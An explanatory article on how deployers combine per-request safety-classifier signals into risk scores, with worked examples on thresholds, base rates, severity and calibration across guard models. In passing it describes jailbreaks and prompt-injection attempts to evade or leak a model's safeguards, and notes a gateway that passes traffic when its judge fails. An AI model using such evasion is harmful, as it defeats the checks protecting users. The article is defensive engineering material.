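# Combining safety classifier outputs into a single risk score for each request

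## What per-request safety signals are and why they are combined

Companies that offer language models to the public usually run classifiers alongside the main model. A classifier takes text or an image and returns a label or a number indicating whether it belongs to an unwanted class, such as hate speech, instructions for building a weapon, or an attempt to get the main model to ignore its safety rules. The testing company Artificial Analysis calls these classifiers guardrail models in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. Some screen the user's prompt before the main model answers it, and others screen the answer, because an innocent-looking prompt can still produce a harmful reply.

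The output of one classifier for one request is a *signal*. A deployment with four classifiers has four signals for each request and one decision to make: let the request through, hold it for a person to look at, hand it to a less capable model, or refuse it. Many deployments get from the four to the one by way of a *composite score*, a single number computed from several signals for the same request. (Scores that rate a whole model on a benchmark, like the averages by which Artificial Analysis ranks guardrail models, are a different thing, since they summarise thousands of prompts and have no bearing on what happens to any one of them.)

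### From request to action

When a user of a chat product types a question, classifiers run before or while the main model answers. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including web search results, files and stored memory. A request can therefore trigger a classifier because of text the user never typed.

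OpenAI's free moderation model covers 13 *harm categories*, such as harassment and self-harm instructions, each with its own definition. For each category, it returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1, which OpenAI describes as the model's confidence that the content belongs there. It also returns one overall flag.

The system must then reduce these outputs to a decision. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library includes a wrapper for the same OpenAI model, documented as *OpenAI Moderation*. The wrapper takes the highest of the 13 scores and rejects the content if that score exceeds 0.5 or if OpenAI's own overall flag is set. *Sentra-Guard* (2025), a research system against adversarial prompts, takes a weighted sum of a classifier's confidence, the prompt's similarity to known attacks, and the output of a general language-inference model. Commercial gateways often use a language model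 as the judge. In LiteLLM's *LLM-as-a-Judge*, the judge gives a score from 0 to 100 on each criterion and a weighted overall score, and the gateway by default blocks anything under 80. If the judge crashes or returns an unreadable verdict, the gateway logs a warning and lets the traffic through.

A *threshold* is the value at which the action changes. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guardrail for prompts in Bangla, has two. It refuses a prompt if the estimated probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it sends the prompt to review if the classifier is unsure, meaning that no class has a probability above 0.55. It allows all other prompts. *Sentra-Guard* blocks a prompt when the sum is above its threshold, and calls in a human expert when the sum is near the threshold or the three signals disagree. Detecting disagreement requires the separate signals, because it can't be recovered from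 their sum.

The action can be something other than allowing or blocking the request. A biology request that trips the classifiers on Fable 5 may go to Claude Opus 5, and a request about offensive hacking techniques may go to Opus 4.8. On some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI holds certain cybersecurity and biology requests for a further automated check, then either lets the answer continue or replaces it with a notice. After a series of risky requests, OpenAI can apply that check to everything an account sends for a while, whatever the subject. With GPT-5, OpenAI sorts requests into risk thresholds. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high thresholds gets errors and a warning email, and eventually loses access to the model.

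The Core Rule Set (CRS), a collection of detection rules for web firewalls, is an older example of this design from outside AI. It assigns points to each suspicious feature of a web request, from 2 for a "notice" to 5 for a "critical" match. According to CRS's *Anomaly Scoring*, each matching rule adds its points to a running total instead of blocking the request itself, and a later step compares the total with a threshold. The recommended threshold is 5, so one critical match is enough to block a request. It is this low because some rare attacks match only one rule, whereas more than 50 rules cover a common attack like SQL injection (smuggling database commands into a web form), which can easily score 15 or 20 points.

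### Probability, odds and errors

A reader may read a score of 0.20 as a *probability*, meaning that one in five requests like this one belongs to the category. The *odds* are the probability of belonging divided by the probability of not belonging, so a probability of 0.20 gives odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, or one to four. The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is −1.39 in this case. A probability of 0.50 has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, and 0.80 has odds of 4 and log-odds of +1.39. The log-odds scale spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1. A drop from 0.01 to 0.001 is only 0.009 in probability but 2.3 in log-odds, and rare harms have probabilities in this low range.

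The share of a classifier's flags that are correct depends on how common the harm is, as well as on how good the classifier is. The *base rate* of a harm category is the share of all requests that belong to it. In ToxicChat, a public test set of real prompts to a chatbot demo, about 7% of prompts are toxic. At that rate, 10,000 requests contain 700 toxic ones. Suppose a classifier flags 560 of the 700 (*true positives*) and 465 of the 9,300 harmless ones (*false positives*). Its *recall*, the share of toxic requests that it catches, is 560/700, or 80%. Its false positive rate is 465/9,300, or 5%. Of its 1,025 flags, a little over half are correct.

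If a harm has a base rate of 0.1%, ten of 10,000 requests belong to the category. A classifier with the same recall and false positive rate as before catches eight of them and also flags about 500 harmless requests. Because the harm is so rare, fewer than 2% of the classifier's flags are correct.

A flag from either classifier multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.05 = 16. This raises the odds from about 0.075 to 1.2 for toxicity, and from about 0.001 to 0.016 for the rare harm. In log-odds, the flag adds 2.77 in both cases. People who combine evidence like to use log-odds because they can add independent pieces of evidence together.

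Lowering a threshold raises recall and false positives together. *BanglaVeilGuard* has a second setting, with refusal at 0.35 instead of 0.43, for operators who want to catch more and can tolerate more false alarms. Anthropic deliberately sets the boundary of its cybersecurity classifiers so that they flag some harmless requests. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

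### Why deployers want one number

Combining a request's four classifier scores into a composite score makes it possible to rank requests. If a review team can read 200 requests a day, the day's requests have to be put in order, but two requests have no natural order when one scores higher on toxicity and the other scores higher on weapons.

A single risk score also leaves only one threshold to tune. Operators of the Core Rule Set commonly start with a threshold as high as 10,000, which blocks practically nothing, then lower it step by step as they eliminate false alarms. With a separate threshold for each of 13 harm categories, they would have to repeat this process 13 times, with very few examples to tune on for the rare categories.

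A single score is also easy to log, chart and explain to a manager. Salesforce returns an overall safety score alongside its category scores for toxicity so that a business has one number to act on. OpenAI suggests using the overall flag for a first pass, then the category scores for routing, audit trails and review queues. It tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

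Some systems don't use a composite score. *PGuard* (2026), which estimates risk from the main model's internal states, raises a flag whenever the probability of any category exceeds that category's threshold. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lets customers of its Gemini models set a separate threshold for each category. Anthropic's redirection sends biology and hacking requests to different models, so it depends on which classifier fired, and a total score alone wouldn't show that.

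### How the signals differ

Signals can differ in scale and in the event they detect, and those events can differ in base rate and severity. Each difference makes the signals' sum or average harder to interpret.

The jailbreak signal differs from the others because it detects attempted evasion, which is not itself a harm. A toxicity classifier looks for abusive language and a weapons classifier for help with weapons, which are harms or lead to them. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards, and how bad it is depends on what the user gets from it. Anthropic writes that some jailbreaks unblock only minor misbehaviour, while others open up a wide range of dangerous outputs. The company makes no effort to stop tricks that get Claude to reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model), because it publishes those prompts anyway.

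Conversely, a plainly worded question about growing a pathogen involves no trick and may score near zero for jailbreaking. The jailbreak signal is better understood as evidence about the other signals. Someone who disguises a request probably expects a refusal, and a disguise that fools the main model might also lower the other classifiers' scores. Products nonetheless add evasion to the sum as one more item. By default, the input check in Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails* gives 40 of 100 points to safety from prompt injection (attempts to override or leak the system prompt), 35 to safety from jailbreaks and 25 to staying on topic. None of these is a harm category, and an off-topic question about recipes loses points on the same scale as an attack.

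Safety scores differ in their range, their direction and whether they can be read as probabilities. *SRD-GUARD* (2026) has four language models rate a prompt from 0 to 10, with 10 the most harmful, and averages the ratings. Cloudera scores requests from 0 to 100, with low scores the most harmful, and blocks those below a pass mark of 70 to 75. These scores are easy to convert to a common scale, but rescaling a rating of 7 out of 10 to 0.7 does not make it a 70% chance of harm. It can be read that way only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that a share p of the requests scored p truly belong to the category. Calibration can also slip when the underlying model changes. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns that policies built on the scores may need adjusting.

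Seven of OpenAI's 13 categories apply only to text, including illicit instructions and sexual content involving minors. For an image sent without text, the model returns a score of 0 in those categories, even though it hasn't checked the image for that content. An average treats that 0 the same as a clean result.

Base rates are hard to know, and the figures that companies publish usually measure something else. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that its safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that they sometimes catch harmless requests. That figure is a flag rate, which can change a lot even if the base rate doesn't. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier, and the new version cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The drop came from redrawing the boundary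 between allowed and blocked content, so it is not evidence of how many people were trying to make a biological weapon.

*Severity* is how bad the harm would be if it happened, not how likely it is. Most classifiers don't report it, but Google Cloud reports both a probability and a severity for each category. In its sample of a blocked response, "dangerous content" has a probability of 0.95 and a severity of only 0.43, and Google notes that low probability can also occur with high severity. The Gemini API uses both numbers by default, while the settings in the Google Cloud console use only the probability.

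OpenAI handles severity more roughly, by splitting off narrower and mostly more serious versions of a category, such as harassment that includes threats. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports accuracy on a measure that rewards catching harmful content without raising false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Harassment scores 0.83 and threatening harassment 0.64; self-harm scores 0.84 and self-harm instructions 0.67. All seven narrower categories score lower than their parent categories. Part of the gap may come from the measure itself, which tends to fall as a category gets rarer, but a deployer who relies on these signals still has the least reliable scores for some of the worst content.

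### Two requests

Two invented requests illustrate these differences. Four classifiers score each request from 0 to 1, one each for jailbreak attempts, toxicity, intent to misuse the answer, and help with weapons.

| Signal | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Toxicity | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Misuse intent | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Weapons help | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Request A could be a profane message that uses a role-play trick. Request B could be a polite technical question that may or may not be about a weapon. A scores higher on three of the four signals, on the average (0.40 against 0.18) and on the highest single signal (0.70 against 0.50). But if B's last score really is a probability, there is an even chance that B is asking for help with a weapon. A reviewer with both in the queue has to decide which to open first.

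## What a single risk score can measure

A composite risk score can measure the probability that a request breaks any rule, the severity of the worst harm the request is likely to cause, its expected harm, or its place in the review queue. These measures can rank the same requests in four different orders, so the request a reviewer should open first depends on which one the score uses.

A third invented request, C, is a short, polite question that scores 0.03 for weapons help and 0 for everything else. The calculations below treat every score as a calibrated probability.

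### Four meanings and four orders

The probability of any violation is the chance that a request belongs to at least one harm category. If toxicity, misuse and weapons help are independent, it equals one minus the product of the chances that the request falls outside each category. This gives 1 − 0.30 × 0.70 × 1.00 = 0.79 for A and 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.56 for B. Overlap between the categories would change these figures but not their order, because A's probability can't be lower than its highest single score, 0.70, and B's can't be higher than the sum of its three, 0.62. (A deployer whose rules forbid jailbreaking would include the jailbreak score and get 0.92 and 0.60.) This probability works well for estimating how much traffic breaks the rules, but it gives an insult the same weight as a recipe for nerve gas.

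Measuring the severity of the worst likely harm requires a severity for each category and a cutoff for "likely". Suppose the severities are 0 for jailbreak, 1 for toxicity, 10 for misuse and 1,000 for weapons help, and that "likely" means a probability of at least 0.25. The worst likely harm is then misuse for A (10) and weapons help for B (1,000), and C has no likely harm. Raising the cutoff to 0.51 reverses the order of A and B, because B then has no likely harm while A still has its toxicity score of 0.70.

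Expected harm has no cutoff. It multiplies each probability by the severity and adds up the results:

- A: 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.00 × 1,000 = 3.7
- B: 0.02 × 1 + 0.10 × 10 + 0.50 × 1,000 = 501.02
- C: 0.03 × 1,000 = 30

B's expected harm is about 135 times A's, although A is more likely to break some rule. The jailbreak score has a severity of 0, so it can matter only as evidence that raises the other probabilities. Expected harms can be added even if the categories aren't independent, but the sum will count the same damage twice if the severities for misuse and weapons both include it. Lenders similarly estimate the chance of default separately from the loss if it happens. C's rank depends on a very small probability. If the true figure is 0.003 rather than 0.03, its expected harm is 3, which is less than A's.

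A request's rank in the review queue should reflect what reviewing it would achieve. If a review prevents all of a request's expected harm, reviewers prevent the most harm by starting with the requests that have the most expected harm per minute of review. Suppose a reviewer can settle A in one minute and C in five, while B needs a specialist for two and a half hours. The expected harm per minute is then 3.7 for A, 3.3 for B and 6.0 for C.

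| What the score measures | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of any violation | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.03 | A, B, C |
| Severity of worst likely harm | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | B, A, C |
| Expected harm | 3.7 | 501 | 30 | B, C, A |
| Expected harm per review minute | 3.7 | 3.3 | 6.0 | C, A, B |

*Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Baki and colleagues, 2022) described how Meta ranked posts for about 15,000 human reviewers. Meta calculated the value of taking down a post by adding a constant to its predicted future views and multiplying the sum by its severity. The constant kept severe posts with few viewers from ranking last. Severity came from reviewers' verdicts and was 0 for a post that broke no rule, so a model fitted to those verdicts predicted the likelihood of a violation multiplied by its severity. The queue then favoured posts for which the value of removal was rising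 fastest, because delay would do the most harm there.

In an August 2021 test covering about 2.1 million reviews, this ranking achieved 13% more total value than Meta's previous ranker with the same reviewing capacity (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%). However, Meta measured value with the same formula it used for ranking, so the gain is only as meaningful as the severities Meta put into it. Requests to a chatbot have no growing audience, but reviewing time is still scarce. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*, a 2024 paper that summarises Meta's practice, lists review time as one of the factors that determine a post's place in the queue.

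### Why confidence is not severity

A classifier's score usually measures the model's confidence that a text belongs to a category. A crude insult is easy to recognise, so a good toxicity classifier might give it 0.99. A question about storing a chemical might come from a student or from someone planning an attack, so an equally good weapons classifier might give it 0.30. The weapons score is lower because the question is ambiguous, even though an attack would do much more harm than an insult.

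Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers using the Gemini API, illustrates the difference between probability and severity with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might be more likely to be unsafe, while a reader might consider the second more severe. The filters in that guide block content based on probability alone. Google Cloud's default method also uses severity, and blocks content if either score reaches the chosen level. This catches severe content that the classifier is unsure about, but it doesn't measure expected harm, because it can also block content that is almost certainly unsafe but would do little harm.

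The likelihood and severity of harm are easy to blur, even when trying to separate them. Meta lists severity, virality and likelihood of violating as the main factors in its review queue, then explains severity as how likely the content is to lead to harm. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) combines likelihood and severity on purpose in a four-level scale for grading answers. An answer is "negligible" if harm is extremely unlikely, and "high" if the worst-case severity is high, so an answer with a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe fits both descriptions. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), which evaluates advice given to vulnerable users, avoids this by rating likelihood and severity on separate scales from 1 to 7.

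Products also differ in which quantity they return. Microsoft's content filters rate the severity of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high. Its jailbreak detector returns only a yes or no. A deployer who converts these outputs to numbers between 0 and 1, then averages them with OpenAI's confidence scores, gets a figure that is neither a probability nor a severity.

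### BingoGuard: severity levels for each topic

*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard model trained to judge both whether an answer is unsafe and how severe the harm is. It has a separate severity rubric for each of 11 topics, including weapons, self-harm, privacy invasion and profanity. Each rubric has a level 0 for safe answers and four levels of harm. The levels depend on seven considerations, including whether an answer discusses an act or gives instructions for it, and whether it targets one person or a group. For privacy invasion, general discussion is level 1, general instructions are level 2, detailed instructions are level 3 and directly usable ones are level 4.

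Existing datasets had few examples at controlled levels of severity, so the team made its own. Language models rewrote harmful answers to fit each level, and human annotators kept the ones that matched the rubric, between 273 and 502 per level. The team then fine-tuned a separate model on each level's examples to generate more. The resulting training set has 54,897 examples, including 2,600 for training on severity. The test set has 988 answers with severity labels that people checked.

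Yin and colleagues used the test set to check whether a guard model's confidence rises with severity, and found that it does so only weakly. They measured the probability that each model gave to the word "unsafe" when judging unsafe answers. For LlamaGuard3, a guard model from Meta, the average was above 0.9 at every severity level and didn't rise steadily. Among 279 questions with several answers of different severity, LlamaGuard3's probabilities ranked the answers in the wrong order for 56 questions, compared with 70 for another model, MD-Judge, and 80 for BingoGuard itself, even though BingoGuard's averages followed the severity levels more closely.

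The training method probably explains why a classifier's probability doesn't measure severity. A model trained on "safe" and "unsafe" labels has the same target for a mildly harmful answer as for an extremely harmful one. If it learned the task perfectly, it would return a probability of 1 for both. More accurate detection therefore can't be expected to make the probability measure severity.

These models also do not always detect the worst content most reliably. LlamaGuard2 detected 73.4% of level 3 answers but 65.6% of level 4 answers. BingoGuard detected 95.2% of level 3 and 96.7% of level 4, but only 19.3% of level 1. BingoGuard's developers had left level 1 answers out of its training data for detection because other benchmarks might class them as safe.

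Asking for the severity level directly worked much better. BingoGuard had an F1 score of 78.4 on this task, compared with 54.3 for GPT-4o with five worked examples. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, and its maximum is 100. People agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.53, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so some of BingoGuard's remaining errors may be cases on which people disagree.

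BingoGuard's levels are also specific to each topic, so a deployer can't assume that level 4 profanity is as bad as level 4 weapons help. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) instead uses one scale for all categories. Harm is minor if simple personal measures can deal with it, moderate if it requires a government or professional agency, and severe if recovery requires national or international resources. This makes the levels easier to compare across topics, but each of the three covers a wide range of outcomes.

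Even within one category, harms vary in severity, so a single fixed severity is an average. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades the actions of AI agents, gives the example of a privacy harm that could be a reversible draft or an irreversible disclosure to outsiders. Multiplying the probability of "privacy" by one fixed severity treats both the same. A deployer with a severity grader could instead multiply the probability of each severity level by that level's severity.

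### FlexGuard: one score for several levels of strictness

A children's education service and a forum for adult fiction might disagree about which content is unsafe. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard model to give each prompt or answer a severity score from 0 to 100, so that each service can set its own threshold. The scale has five tiers of 20 points each, from benign to extreme. A strict threshold blocks content that scores 20 or more, a moderate one 40 or more, and a loose one 60 or more.

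To get training scores, Ding and colleagues asked a large language model to grade examples using a written rubric. They then rescaled the grades to fit the examples' existing labels, putting safe ones between 0 and 40 and unsafe ones between 30 and 100. After rescaling, the best grader's agreement with people rose from 69.9% to 72.1% on prompts and from 63.2% to 65.1% on answers. They then trained FlexGuard with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for naming the right category and for giving a score close to the target. By a "calibrated" risk score, they mean one adjusted to match labels and severity tiers, so a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of harm.

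The accompanying test, FlexBench, has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompt-and-answer pairs. Half are benign, and the rest are split evenly among the four harmful tiers. The strict setting counts all four harmful tiers as unsafe, the moderate setting permits the low tier, and the loose setting permits the low and moderate tiers. The team tuned each open model's threshold separately for each setting. The table below gives the F1 scores on prompts, with the first row calculated for a system that flags everything.

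| System | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| BingoGuard | 81.8 | 72.5 | 68.3 |
| FlexGuard | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |

The F1 score of Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, falls 16 points between the strict and loose settings, while FlexGuard's falls about 6. Some decline is expected because only a quarter of the prompts count as unsafe in the loose setting, compared with half in the strict one. A classifier that catches 85% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 15% of safe ones would fall from 85 to 74. This effect doesn't explain FlexGuard's advantage over the other models, since all of them were tested on the same prompts. Even with a tuned threshold, LlamaGuard3 did no better than flagging everything in two of the three settings, which suggests that its confidence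 is of little use for separating mild harm from no harm.

The comparison with BingoGuard is a little unfair on prompts, because BingoGuard learned to grade the severity of answers. The gap is narrower on answers, where BingoGuard averages 76.6 over the three settings and FlexGuard averages 80.3. When Ding and colleagues removed the reward for accurate scores and kept only the one for categories, FlexGuard's average on prompts fell from 81.8 to 69.7, so much of its performance came from learning severity.

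All of this evidence is in English, and the team describes its tiers as a tool for controlled evaluation, not as universal standards. A severity score also leaves out uncertainty. A score of 50 could mean that the content is definitely moderately severe, or that it is equally likely to be harmless or extreme. Request B is the second kind, and a deployer might want to send it to a specialist instead of treating it like a moderately offensive joke.

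### When to multiply and when to add

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, built a benchmark of 2,400 hazardous science questions and scored each answer with a formula:

S = H × R × (E + N) / 8

H is the severity of the question, from 1 to 5. R is 1 if the model answers and 0 if it refuses, so a refusal always scores 0. E and N both range from 1 to 4. E measures how complete and workable the instructions are, and N measures how much the answer adds to what is easy to find publicly. If a model answers a question of severity 5 with common knowledge and leaves out most of the steps (E = 1, N = 1), the score is 5 × 1 × (1 + 1)/8 = 1.25. A question of severity 3 with a fully workable answer that is hard to find elsewhere (E = 4, N = 3) scores 3 × 1 × (4 + 3)/8 ≈ 2.6.

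Multiplication makes sense here because the factors describe one harm. A response can help someone hurt people only if the subject is dangerous and the model answers. If either condition fails, the other can't make up for it. Expected harm is probability times severity for the same reason.

Separate harms don't depend on each other in this way. Being polite doesn't make a request for weapons help any safer. If a deployer multiplied the toxicity and weapons scores, B would get 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01, and its low toxicity would remove almost all of the weapons risk from the score. Adding the two expected harms keeps the weapons term intact whatever the toxicity score is.

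SciHazard adds E and N, which is harder to justify. An answer with rare information (N = 4) but almost all of its critical steps missing (E = 1) gets 5/8 of the maximum for that question. Multiplying the two instead, as E × N / 16, would give it 1/4. Addition is better if rare information is dangerous even without a procedure, because an expert could supply the missing steps, while multiplication is better if the main worry is a novice who needs every step. StrongReject, an older score that Li and colleagues tested, averages how convincing and how specific an answer is. It has no term for severity, so equally detailed answers about a prank and a nerve agent could get the same score.

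Three experts graded the answers to 173 questions to test whether splitting harm into parts helps. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.57 for a single overall harm rating, 0.81 for E, 0.77 for N and 0.83 for the composite. The results for E and N are better evidence than the composite, which also includes the question's severity. Severity appears to be a fixed label shared by all three experts, which would raise agreement automatically. The automated version of SciHazard's score matched the experts' composite much better than rival methods did, but it had an advantage because that composite used SciHazard's formula.

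The benchmark results show why a deployer should keep the component measurements as well as the total score. OpenAI's o3 refused 82.2% of the hazardous questions, and its average score of 0.60 was the lowest of all the systems tested. On the questions it answered, its average was 3.37, one of the highest. GPT-5.4 refused only 18.8% and averaged 1.44 overall, but 1.78 on the questions it answered. Anyone who expects attackers to get past refusals would care more about the averages for answered questions, although the two models didn't answer the same ones. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, reports refusals, the severity of the answers given and the expected harm as three separate figures.

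### Whether severities can share a scale

Calculating expected harm requires measuring severity on a *ratio scale*, like weight or money, so that one harm can be called ten times as severe as another rather than just ranked above it. Critics can reasonably object that no such scale exists for harms as different as an insult, a privacy breach and a chemical attack. These harms fall on different people, and nobody has a good way to show that helping with a weapon is 1,000 times as bad as an insult rather than 100 or 100,000 times.

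Severity levels from a rubric don't solve this, because they usually rank harms without measuring how much worse one is than another. *Safe for Whom?* rates likelihood and severity on seven-point scales. Multiplying the two would give the same score, 7, to a virtually certain harm of the lowest severity and to a harm of the highest severity with negligible likelihood. Similarly, SciHazard's formula gives the most severe questions only five times the weight of the mildest, because the levels are numbered 1 to 5 and not based on any estimate of the damage.

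A deployer who sets thresholds in more than one category has already chosen a ratio between their severities. Let c be the harm of wrongly refusing a harmless request, and let s, the severity, be the harm of allowing a harmful one. If a request has probability p of being harmful, the expected harm is p × s from allowing it and (1 − p) × c from refusing it. The two are equal when p is at the threshold t, so s = c × (1 − t)/t. Blocking toxicity at 0.50 implies a severity equal to c, and blocking weapons help at 0.01 implies 99 times c, so a deployer with these two thresholds is treating weapons help as 99 times as bad as toxicity, even if no one has stated that ratio. The Mozilla.ai wrapper's single cutoff of 0.5 for all 13 OpenAI categories implies that they are all equally bad.

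This inference assumes that scores are calibrated and that wrongful refusals are equally harmful in every category. Turning away a vaccine researcher might well do more harm than blocking a harmless joke. Deployers may also choose a threshold because the law requires it or because a classifier is poor. The implied ratio therefore shows how a system behaves, and the deployer still has to decide whether that behaviour is right.

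Even strict rules usually involve a trade-off between missing harmful content and blocking harmless content. Google always blocks content that endangers child safety and doesn't let developers adjust this, but the filter still uses a threshold. Unless that threshold is so low that everything is blocked, it allows some missed cases to avoid blocking harmless content, which again implies a finite ratio.

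The exact ratio often matters less than the objection suggests. If the severities of toxicity and misuse stay at 1 and 10, B has more expected harm than A as long as the severity of weapons help is above 5.4. Anyone who thinks weapons help is at least as bad as ordinary misuse will therefore rank B above A, without having to defend the figure of 1,000. C's ranking depends more on the exact severity, because C has more expected harm than A only if the severity of weapons help is above about 123.

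## Calibration within and across harm categories

The expected harms of requests A, B and C are valid only if every score is a calibrated probability. If B's weapons score of 0.50 corresponded to a 1% chance of harm, B's expected harm would fall from 501 to 11, which is less than C's 30. Few guard models return scores that a deployer can use as probabilities without adjustment, and the right adjustment differs by harm category.

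### Calibration and ranking

A score for a harm category is calibrated if, for every value p,

P(the request belongs to the category | its score is p) = p

The definition refers to a particular stream of requests, so a classifier can be calibrated on one service's traffic and miscalibrated on another's.

Calibration is separate from ranking ability, which is how reliably harmful requests score higher than harmless ones. Halving every score of a calibrated classifier ruins its calibration but leaves its ranking unchanged. A classifier that returned 0.07 for every prompt in ToxicChat would be calibrated, because about 7% of those prompts are toxic, but it couldn't rank them.

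Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared 13 guard models, including their own LLaDA-Guard. They measured how well each model ranked prompts using the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds and has a maximum of 100. On ToxicChat, the largest Qwen3Guard model ranked prompts better than LLaDA-Guard, with 89.8 against 84.5. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, however, Qwen3Guard had a lower F1 score, 68.9 against 77.6, because 0.5 was a poor threshold for its scores.

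A deployer doesn't need calibrated scores to rank requests within one category. But adding expected harms across categories requires calibration, because a score that is ten times too high in one category makes that category's contribution to the total ten times too large.

### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To calculate it, an evaluator sorts requests into bins by score and finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of requests that are actually harmful. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of requests in each bin. Studies typically use ten or more bins, but three are enough to illustrate the calculation on 1,000 invented requests:

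| Score | Requests | Average score | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 600 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 300 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

ECE = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.09

The ECE is therefore 0.09. The largest single gap, 0.30, is the *maximum calibration error*. Plotting the share of harmful requests in each bin against the bin's average score gives a calibration curve, or reliability diagram. A calibrated classifier's curve follows the diagonal. *Probability calibration*, a guide from the scikit-learn software library, explains these curves in more detail.

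ECE is much less informative for a rare harm, because nearly all the scores sit near zero. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests ask for help with weapons:

| Score | Requests | Average score | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 99,800 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.0006 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The ECE is only 0.14% because the lowest bin has 99.8% of the weight. But in every bin, the scores are more than twice the actual rate of harm. They predict about 100 harmful requests in the lowest bin and 90 in the highest, when each has 40. A useless classifier that returned 0 for every request would have a lower ECE of 0.10%.

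Comparing predicted and actual counts, as in the previous paragraph, reveals the problem, as does using narrower bins at low scores, such as 0.0001 to 0.001 and 0.001 to 0.01. Bins with equal numbers of requests help less. With ten of them in this example, the top bin would still mix the 200 highest-scoring requests with 9,800 that score near zero.

The way many studies define calibration causes another problem. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines it for the model's confidence in whichever label it chose, so an unsafe score of 0.10 counts as 0.90 confidence in "safe". Most research on guard models does the same. Suppose a model gives 100 requests an unsafe score of 0.90, and half of them are harmful. It gives another 800 a score of 0.10, and 5% of those are harmful. Its chosen label is right for 50 + 760 = 810 of the 900 requests, or 90%,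 matching its confidence, so its ECE under this definition is zero. But a deployer who multiplied its unsafe scores by severity would get an expected harm nearly double the true figure for the first group and exactly double for the second.

### Why the same score can mean different risks

A score of 0.70 from a toxicity classifier and a score of 0.70 from a weapons classifier can correspond to very different risks in deployment, even if both scores are accurate on the data used to build the classifiers.

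Part of the reason is that people label training data by different rules. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combines seven safety datasets into one test with a common label, "flag" or "do not flag". In BeaverTails, a prompt and answer count as harmful if they fall into any of 14 categories. ToxiGen has toxicity ratings from 1 to 5, and Hu counted 4 and 5 as harmful, counted 1 and 2 as harmless, and left out the 3s. A classifier trained on labels like these gets no examples of borderline text, so its score for such text is a guess. If the people labelling weapons data marked every question about explosives as harmful, a score of 0.70 would mean a 70% chance that a request is about explosives, and many of those requests would come from students and miners.

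The mix of harmful and harmless training examples also affects calibration. Developers often use a far larger share of harmful examples than real traffic contains, because a classifier learns little about a harm from a handful of cases. Lek and colleagues, for example, trained LLaDA-Guard on 20,000 safe and 20,000 unsafe examples. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains that a classifier's probabilities reflect the base rates in its training data, unless the classes are weighted differently during training, in which case the weights set the base rates. A classifier trained on a balanced mix without such weights therefore behaves as if half of all requests were harmful.

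### Correcting for the base rate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, shows how to move a score from one base rate to another. Let x be the text of a request and π the base rate. In terms of odds,

odds of harm given x = [P(x | harmful) / P(x | harmless)] × π/(1 − π)

The first factor, the *likelihood ratio*, is how much more often this text occurs among harmful requests than among harmless ones. The second is the odds before anyone reads the request. If harmful requests look the same in deployment as in training, and so do harmless ones, the likelihood ratio doesn't change. Dividing the deployment version of the formula by the training version cancels it out:

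deployed odds = training odds × [π_d/(1 − π_d)] ÷ [π_t/(1 − π_t)]

Here π_t is the base rate in training and π_d is the base rate in deployment. The correction adds the same constant to the log-odds of every score, so it doesn't change the ranking. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) credits an equivalent formula to Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002).

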